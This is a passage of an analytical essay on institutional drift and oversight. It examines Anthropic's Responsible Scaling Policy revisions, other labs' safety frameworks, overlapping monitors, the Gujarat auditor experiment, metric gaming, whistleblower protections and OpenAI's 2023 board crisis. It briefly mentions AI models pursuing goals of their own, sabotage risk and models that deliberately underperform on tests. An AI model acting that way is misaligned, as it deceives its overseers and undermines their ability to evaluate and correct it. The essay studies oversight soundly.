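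The three-day overrun was about 3% of the three-month interval, and Anthropic responded by doubling the interval. It gave the plausible explanation that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. This could be double-loop learning, but a company that only wanted an easier rule would have made the same change and given the same reason. In Anthropic's favour, it reported a breach that outsiders would probably never have discovered.

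In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and that same month put the standard into force for the first time. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected that danger.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's obligations |
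|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer evaluation interval; wider escape clause; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; research threshold split in two | Slightly tighter |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders excluded from security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; regular risk reports added | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
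| 3.1 | April 2026 | Research threshold clarified | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for new biological and chemical weapons revised | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed; fewer staff guaranteed full risk reports; redactions must be disclosed | Mixed |

Most of the loosening concerns what Anthropic must do, and most of the tightening since 2026 concerns what it must tell people.

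### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version kept the existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the implied promise to pause. More demanding measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing a model, became recommendations for the entire industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose safety goals it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report explaining how dangerous it believes its models are and why it is proceeding despite the risk.

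An appendix still contains a promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong precautions and it has not yet matched them. So Anthropic has retained the promise for situations where *c* is small, because it has a significant lead or its rivals are taking similar precautions.

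When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it openly explained what had gone wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger and get governments involved. Instead, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished after more powerful models had come out. Federal action on safety had barely started, and some safeguards that later levels called for looked impossible for one company to build.

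Its central argument is about collective action. If Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the pledge and already had competitors. Anthropic also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast". Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want the wrong thing once he heard the Sirens. A company that expects commercial pressure to distort its judgement has the same reason to bind itself, though Anthropic would reply that its pledge does not bind its competitors.

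Anthropic's complaint about perverse incentives is stronger. Crossing a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a halt, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed it, so its staff had a reason to keep finding that the model hadn't. Removing the penalty fixes this, but giving the decision to somebody else would also have fixed it and would have preserved the pledge. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations exist even to review its risk reports, and it is treating outside review as an experiment.

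Anthropic also found fixed lists of safeguards "overly rigid" for models that nobody had built yet. It now prefers to ask whether a developer can make a strong argument for safety. This avoids outdated rules but makes the standard vague again. Anthropic partly acknowledges this when it warns that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. He thinks breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another in future. The escape clause partly answers this criticism, since it meant the pledge was never unconditional. But Williams and Freund point out that many people took the pledge as binding and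 that Anthropic didn't correct them.

Their verdict is mixed. They disliked losing the pledge because it had made releasing an unsafe model a public scandal. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release will cause less of one. A real pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure. They welcome the new reports, especially because these cover models that Anthropic uses only internally. However, Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and they think it could have made more unconditional promises, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

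The roadmap already provides an example of self-grading. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the full text of past goals, with dates. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's safeguards that would match or beat the participants in its public bug bounty programme by January 2027. Anthropic declared this complete in October 2026 after comparing the method with the participants. Because the original wording remains available, an outsider can at least see that the company didn't weaken the goal before declaring it complete.

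### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research show the difficulty of letting a company define what triggers its own obligations. From March 2025 there were two, and a model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and the duty to make the case. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which gave the public some of what the old duty would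 have provided.

The remaining threshold was roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of researchers, which can double without doubling progress. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Suppose other sources of improvement declined enough to halve the pace, but AI tools kept it level. AI would then be doubling the rate of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating, which a level trend doesn't show.

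That revision took effect on 8 July. METR, an evaluation organisation, later examined Anthropic's position as of 15 July. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, just short of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not yet crossed the threshold.

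In May 2025, February 2026 and perhaps July 2026, rules changed shortly before they would have applied. That looks suspicious, but honest learning would produce much the same timing, because people often find the flaws in a rule only when they are about to use it. In an amended share prospectus of 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think that its newest model met the threshold, so it could have waited, and the fact that it didn't counts against the suspicion. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may help to explain why the news appeared there first.

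Anthropic has also slowed down more than its written promises require. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for such waits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would recognise that safe AI was impossible, or would then stop. The people who choose a discretionary delay can end it whenever they like, even if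 it is as long as a mandatory one.

### Whether the change was drift

Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy, and the company always described it as a living document. If the policy concerned only Anthropic, that would be enough to show that version 3.0 wasn't drift. But Anthropic also presented the policy as a public commitment, and employees, customers and legislators may have acted on it. Nobody had agreed beforehand whether these groups had any say in changing it.

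The signs that Finnveden and colleagues proposed don't settle whether version 3.0 counts as drift either. One sign is contradiction, which depends on which document counts as the reference goal. Version 3.0 comes close to contradicting the 2023 pledge, but it may be a reasonable change of tactics for the broader aim of making AI development safer, if Anthropic is right about its competitors. And Anthropic changed the rule before the rule required a pause, so there is no forbidden act to cite as evidence.

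Whether a summary is rejected, meaning that holders of the original goal hear a fair account and are appalled, depends on the length of the account. Supporters of the policy in 2023 would presumably have hated to hear that Anthropic would drop the pause because rivals were racing. They might have softened on hearing about the escape clause and the new reports. Similarly, Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative" but became more positive as they studied the details. It is hard to say which reaction should count, because close study can correct a hasty judgement but also exposes readers to the company's own arguments at length.

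The remaining sign is a decision that depends on facts that should be irrelevant, and people disagree about which facts those are in this case. Under the 2023 text, what competitors did mattered only in an extreme emergency, but under the 2026 text it matters a great deal. It would be a bad sign if fear of losing customers moved the board, but fear of losing influence over safety would support the same decision. Outsiders can't rerun the board's discussion without the commercial pressure to see whether the decision would change. The three signs establish at most that Anthropic weakened its own commitment openly and for reasons that also suited its business.

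### Other laboratories

Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and Williams and Freund feared that some would treat Anthropic's retreat as permission to weaken theirs. The loosening had begun earlier, in April 2025, when OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions included acknowledging the change publicly and judging that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and added new areas of research, such as models that deliberately underperform on tests. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that its published list of changes left out a cut in the testing of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular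 use), and a change log is much less useful if the institution can leave things out of it.

Google DeepMind loosened its safety framework in February 2025 by making its adoption of the safety measures partly dependent on what other developers did. That September it tightened the framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of AI. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, although Mowshowitz reports that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they were promised.

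Governments have begun to take some of these choices away from the companies. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also makes the public change log a legal duty, since developers must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, and explains in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important measures against catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on internal use. If the law covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic's own board can still amend the company's promise to explain changes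 to the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

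## Noticing drift: audits, overlapping monitors and dissent

Somebody has to check an institution's conduct against its published goal and log of changes. Every monitor misses some drift, so an institution may employ several whose work overlaps. This overlap is easy to cut from a budget because having two offices examine the same thing looks wasteful.

The political scientist Martin Landau defended this apparent waste in a 1969 article on duplication in government. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes his argument that nobody could detect errors in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts". People need a second figure to compare with the first to notice that it is wrong. The inspectors who went through patients' records at the veterans' hospital in Phoenix were in effect counting the waiting times again.

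### The case against lean organisations

In 1973 Landau described a self-correcting organisation that would borrow its methods from science, an idea Landau and Chisholm (1988) revisit in *The Arrogance of Optimism*. Scientists accept a claim only after colleagues have tried to refute it, under rules that deliberately make proof difficult. In most offices, whoever holds the senior post settles questions of fact, so a mistaken assumption can become policy. A self-correcting organisation would treat its plans as guesses and assign someone to try to refute them.

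Landau and Chisholm argue mainly against efficiency, because an organisation that runs on the fewest people and machines it can has nothing in reserve when one fails. In 1983, soon after Chrysler had installed an assembly line that kept no stock of parts, a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not on strike. Unlike a spare part, a spare monitor can reveal a fault as well as serve as a backup. The Boeing 747 had three inertial navigation systems, so its crew could fly on if one failed and could see when one disagreed with the other two.

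Landau and Chisholm's remedy is to "institutionalize disappointment", which means setting up permanent procedures that assume any plan may be wrong. Independent experts outside the chain of command look for ways the plan could fail and separate minor failures from catastrophic ones. Engineers can do this by asking what would happen if each part broke. They can also start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, which is a better way to find safeguards that might fail together. NASA used such methods in the Apollo programme, and a unit outside the chain of command reviewed every critical decision, including launches. Landau and Chisholm blame the loss of Challenger on NASA's later decision to remove checks like these to save money.

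Landau and Chisholm's evidence is a set of cases whose outcomes were already known. Apollo's checks did not prevent a fire that killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. Many lean organisations presumably escape scholars' attention because they never have a disaster. Landau and Chisholm accept that spending on reliability must stop being worthwhile at some point. They don't estimate where, though they cite an engineer who knew of no programme that had reached it.

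### When monitors share a weakness

In one of their stories, a chief petty officer on a nuclear-powered ship complained that nobody trusted him, because other people kept checking his work. His supervisor replied that everyone makes mistakes, but the chance of two, three or four attentive experts making the same mistake at the same time approaches zero.

That is true if their mistakes are independent. Suppose that each of three monitors misses drift 30% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that they share a weakness, such as a faulty gauge they all rely on, which blinds all of them 10% of the time. If each monitor still misses 30% overall, it must miss two-ninths of the drift in the other 90% of cases, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3. For *n* monitors:

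P(all miss) = 0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)ⁿ

| Number of monitors | All miss the drift, if independent | All miss the drift, with a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

When several monitors fail together because of a shared weakness, engineers call it a common-cause failure. With these numbers, hiring more monitors would reduce the share of drift that an institution with three monitors misses by at most one percentage point, and never below 10%. If the institution instead halved the shared weakness, so that it blinded all three monitors only 5% of the time, they would all miss about 6.7% of drift, even if each still missed 30% overall.

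A shared weakness is hard to detect because each monitor's own record is the same whether or not the monitors share one. An institution could plant known errors and count how many two monitors both miss. Out of 100 planted errors, it should expect both to miss about 9 if the monitors are independent and about 14 if they share this weakness. Chance alone could produce a difference that small, so a reliable test would need several hundred errors. Even then, the test would reveal only weaknesses that the planted errors exploit, and whoever plants them may have the same blind spots as the monitors.

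Overlap can make monitors careless too. If each of two monitors relies on the other and starts missing 60% of drift instead of 30%, together they miss 36%, which is more than the 30% one careful monitor would miss alone.

Money is probably the most familiar weakness that monitors share. Auditors who are all paid by the companies they audit have the same reason to overlook the same things, however many auditors there are. Training is another, since people who learned from the same teachers or events tend to find the same things normal. Engineers at NASA and its contractor, for example, had all watched the same shuttles land safely with damaged O-rings. Monitors may also depend on the same data. METR used Anthropic's private figures to estimate how far AI had sped up the company's progress, and a second evaluator using those figures would inherit any error in them. The economists David Scharfstein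 and Jeremy Stein argued in 1990 that experts may follow the crowd to protect their reputations, because being wrong along with everyone else is less damaging than being wrong alone.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how money influences auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire auditors, who visit in three seasons of the year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. Under the rules, the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost an estimated 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking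 all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to it for 2009 and 2010. They picked an auditor for each of these plants by lot and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that did not compete for audit work repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay also depended on accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees an audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

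Near the end, the colleges also took fresh measurements at some plants under the old system. The auditors at these plants did not know that anyone would check their work. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it).

| Readings just under the limit | According to auditors | According to the colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
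| New system | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system reported only 7% of particle readings as over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, and the new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Plants also responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator.

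In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more honestly under the new one. The regulator therefore couldn't have solved the problem by striking off a few dishonest firms. More auditors hired in the old way would have had the same weakness, and would have given each plant more lenient ones to choose from. Similarly, private garages in New York passed more cars on their pollution tests when they had more competitors.

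The experiment cannot show which part of the new system mattered most, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. It also lasted only two years, and plants and auditors might have found ways around the system given more time. Gujarat's regulator was also willing to punish plants, and had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten in the year before the study. Where nobody acts on audits, better auditors might make the reports more accurate without making the air cleaner.

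### Making measures harder to game

The auditors under Gujarat's new system knew that somebody might check a reading, but not which one. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends this kind of randomisation, among other defences, for measures that people have a reason to game. How well it works depends on the penalty. Suppose a false reading gains an auditor 1,000 rupees, which the auditor keeps even if caught, and every check exposes the lie. If each reading has a one in five chance of being checked, a purely self-interested auditor will be honest only if the penalty is more than 5,000 rupees.

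An institution can also randomise the measure, for example by drawing lots at the end of the year to decide how much each component counts. Nobody can then be sure which component is worth gaming. But random weights will fit the goal less well than carefully chosen ones, and staff may feel that their pay depends on luck.

Secrecy works on a similar principle, because people can't aim at a measure they don't know. They still have to understand the goal, or the reward will look arbitrary and won't motivate them. The measure also becomes harder to keep secret over time, because staff see who gets rewarded and work out why, and a manager whose own results depend on theirs may tell them what it is. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy is most useful for a measure that an institution uses once and then replaces, as schools do when they write new exam questions each year.

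Another defence is to use several different measures. If officials judge a school only on reading and arithmetic, the school has a reason to neglect science. Even a crude measure of science would help. Adding measures can also make gaming harder, because a trick that improves one result may spoil another. But Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects achieves nothing if they cheat in all the tests. This is the same kind of common-cause failure that can affect overlapping monitors.

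Evaluators can also decide which measures to count after the work is over. If they say in advance that they will discard any measure that people have gamed, people have less reason to game them. However, deciding afterwards lets evaluators favour their friends or justify a decision they had already made, and staff learn too late what they should have done differently. Manheim suggests leaving only part of the measure open, such as the weights, and having someone not directly involved settle that part.

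These defences all keep people uncertain about how others will judge them, which is hard for a public body to do because it owes them fairness and an explanation. Manheim describes two defences that don't rely on uncertainty. First, before introducing a measure, its designers can imagine how they would cheat. The schedulers in Phoenix could probably have told the designers how to make a recorded wait zero. Second, an institution can use a measure only to find problems, without attaching rewards to it. If waiting times had not counted towards managers' appraisals, the hospital would have had less reason to falsify them, but also less pressure to shorten them. Manheim argues from examples and doesn't test how well the defences work. The Gujarat experiment supports random checking, but only in combination with independent pay.

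### Exit and voice

Employees see things that outside measures miss. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), as a customer does by switching to a rival, or stay and complain (voice). Leaders can learn from exit that something is wrong, but little about what it is. Complaints can be much more specific, but making them takes effort and may bring punishment.

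Hirschman asked why Nigeria's railways kept performing badly even though lorries were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to the roads, so the railway lost the people who would have complained loudest. It could survive without their money because the state would cover its losses. Similarly, when an institution drifts from its goal, the staff most attached to that goal may be the first to resign. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by keeping such people long enough to argue, and that leaders would listen more closely to someone who might credibly leave.

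Voice also depends on the listener. Landau and Chisholm retell a story from the Vietnam War about Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state. *The New York Times* had reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and that evening Rusk denounced the newspaper for lying. Some weeks later the consul admitted to a *Times* journalist that the report was true. He had denied it because he could tell from the way Rusk asked that Rusk did not want it to be true. Rusk had two sources, as Landau recommends, but this was little help because he had already decided which one to believe. Landau and Chisholm think President Franklin Roosevelt handled the problem better, by giving agencies overlapping responsibilities and using one source of information to challenge another.

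### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) investigated which monitors catch wrongdoing. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, all of which had led to shareholder lawsuits that the researchers judged not to be frivolous. For each case, they searched about 800 news articles to find who first began to expose the fraud. For Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* and not Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower. They excluded frauds that companies had revealed themselves, which left 152.

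| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |

The SEC and the auditors, whose formal duties come closest to looking for fraud, together exposed fewer than one in five of these cases. Giving more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements raises the media's share to almost a quarter and lowers the auditors' to 7%. Nobody can count the frauds that auditors deterred or stopped early, so these figures don't prove that auditors are useless. But they do suggest that an institution is safer with many kinds of monitor, who learn things in different ways and answer to different people. For example, an industry regulator may find a fraud while checking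 something else, and an employee may notice one during ordinary work.

Auditors have more information than most outsiders but little reason to use it against a client. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light in some other way and 5% of auditors of large companies in general. Exposing fraud didn't bring them significantly more new business either. Audits also rely on "information that the company itself provides", as the head of one large accounting firm explained. Still, auditors' share of fraud detections rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard had given them more responsibility for finding fraud.

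Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. More than a third hid their identity. Of those whose names became public, 82% said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again". These figures come from only 27 employee cases, and some of the employees may have gone public because they had already lost their jobs. But those who stayed silent probably expected even worse, since they had the same choice and decided not to speak.

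Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This is especially relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for how regulated an industry was and how many layers of management its companies had. They also found no sign that the prospect of a reward had produced more frivolous lawsuits. But they found no evidence that the protection against retaliation in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had encouraged more employees to come forward, though they had only about two years of data after it passed. Protection makes speaking up less risky, but gives an employee no new reason to do it. Rewards are limited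 too, because they have to be paid out of recovered money, and a charity that slowly drifts from its purpose may have broken no law and owe nobody anything.

### Outside reviewers at AI laboratories

AI companies face no close equivalent of the compulsory financial audit. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside evaluators, but not to hire any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Companies that sign it agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

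Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to obtain an outside review of a risk report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that too much was removed, so none of them can block that finding alone. But Anthropic itself decides whether a model has passed the threshold. When it said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied partly on models it still expected to build, so it isn't clear whether the second requirement applies yet.

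Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. A reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people who do the work cannot have a close personal relationship with anyone there.

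These are real safeguards, but Gujarat's old system also had safeguards on paper. Anthropic selects its own reviewers, although the trust must approve them, and the policy does not specify who pays. The policy excludes reviewers who owe their income and standing "entirely" to working with AI companies such as Anthropic. Read literally, that would allow a reviewer who gets nine-tenths of its income from them. If several AI companies paid into a common fund and an outside body assigned the reviewers, the system would be much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat. But there are so few qualified reviewers that assigning them at random might make little difference.

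About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover results, so it cannot show whether the policy makes anyone safer.

Employees can act as monitors too. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. But they all work for the company, and many presumably own shares in it. Because they probably have many of the same weaknesses as monitors, 200 employees may add much less scrutiny than a few outsiders would.

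### Protection for AI whistleblowers

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the report. In Hirschman's terms, the company had attached a financial penalty to voice, even for people who had chosen exit.

SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger connected with a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or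 cause more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

SB 53's main weakness is that it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. In the fraud cases, employees were useful partly because they came across evidence while doing other work. SB 53 may not protect an engineer who discovers by chance that a safety test was rigged, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also offers no reward for reporting. If the evidence from Sarbanes-Oxley is a guide, the new law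 may do more for people who would have spoken up anyway than for those who would have kept quiet.

European law covers more people, protecting contractors and former staff as well as employees. The EU's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 to protect workers throughout the industry.

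Anthropic has a separate procedure for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff can report anonymously or by name, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. This redundancy is sensible because it prevents one person from burying a report by ignoring it. Anthropic promises to investigate each report, protect the person who made it, and update the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach with a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly but does not have to tell the public. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

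AIWI, which analysed a version of the procedure, points out that the procedure is not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while other misconduct comes under policies that Anthropic had not published at the time. It also doesn't cover drift that happens through a change to the policy itself. An employee who believed in February 2026 that dropping the pause commitment betrayed the company's purpose had no breach to report, because the board had changed the rule properly. That employee could still have objected in public. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns, or from revealing that such an agreement exists.

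## Who can force a correction, and why they often do not

An accurate report of drift changes nothing until an overseer acts on it, and at Rochdale, the Dutch housing corporation, nobody acted for years. Overseers may hold back even if they are neither corrupt nor lazy, because using their power burdens them and mostly benefits other people.

### The overseer's decision

Suppose someone tells a board that the company it oversees is drifting from its goal. Let *p* be the chance that the report is right, *h* the harm that a correction would avoid, *s* the chance that an attempt at correction succeeds, and *c* the cost to the directors of trying. They will act only if

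p × h × s > c

The directors do the weighing, so *h* is how much the harm matters to them. A director may care about strangers but still care less about their losses than about losing a seat on the board.

Suppose *h* is 100 and *c* is 20, in the same arbitrary units, and *s* is 0.5. The board acts once it is more than 40% sure of the report, because 20 / (100 × 0.5) = 0.4. If the cost doubles to 40, it must be more than 80% sure. If the cost passes 50, the board will not act even if it is certain the report is right, so the institution gains nothing by hiring better auditors.

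Overseers that depend on the institution have a higher *c*. An overseer that gets all its information from managers has to pay for its own investigation before it can challenge them, and managers who resent the challenge can tell it less the next year. If the institution also pays or reappoints the overseer, a dispute puts its income or position at risk. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured what share of American companies' directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office. Where that share was larger, chief executives earned more and were less likely to be dismissed for poor results. Part of this pattern may arise because chief executives who are good at the job stay longer, so more directors join during their tenure.

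Boards also get more blame for sacking an honest chief executive than for keeping a bad one. Newspapers will report the sacking, while a board that keeps a bad chief executive can usually share the blame with auditors and regulators or attribute the results to bad luck.

The chance of success, *s*, depends partly on what other people expect. If staff and investors think a board will lose a fight with its chief executive, they have good reason to side with the chief executive, and the board then loses, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

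### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money. OpenAI's charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, but had no seat on the board and accepted a cap on its profits. On paper the board was an unusually strong overseer, because it could dismiss the chief executive and investors could not dismiss its directors.

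On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned from Twitter about ChatGPT's release in 2022. The directors gave few details in public and warned Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also stood to lose money, because a planned sale of staff shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

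Nobody went to court to dispute the board's right to dismiss Altman. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, though it thought his conduct did not require his removal. The board lost because OpenAI's staff could take their knowledge elsewhere and the company's main funder was ready to hire them. If the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of the company but been left with almost no staff.

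This was a failed correction only if the directors were right about Altman, and they have never published their full reasons. If they were wrong, the employees corrected the board. Either way, the directors' right to dismiss him gave them little power when staff and funders preferred to leave with him. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That seems slightly inaccurate, since the nonprofit did try once, in 2023, but could not enforce its decision.

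### The attorneys general and the restructuring

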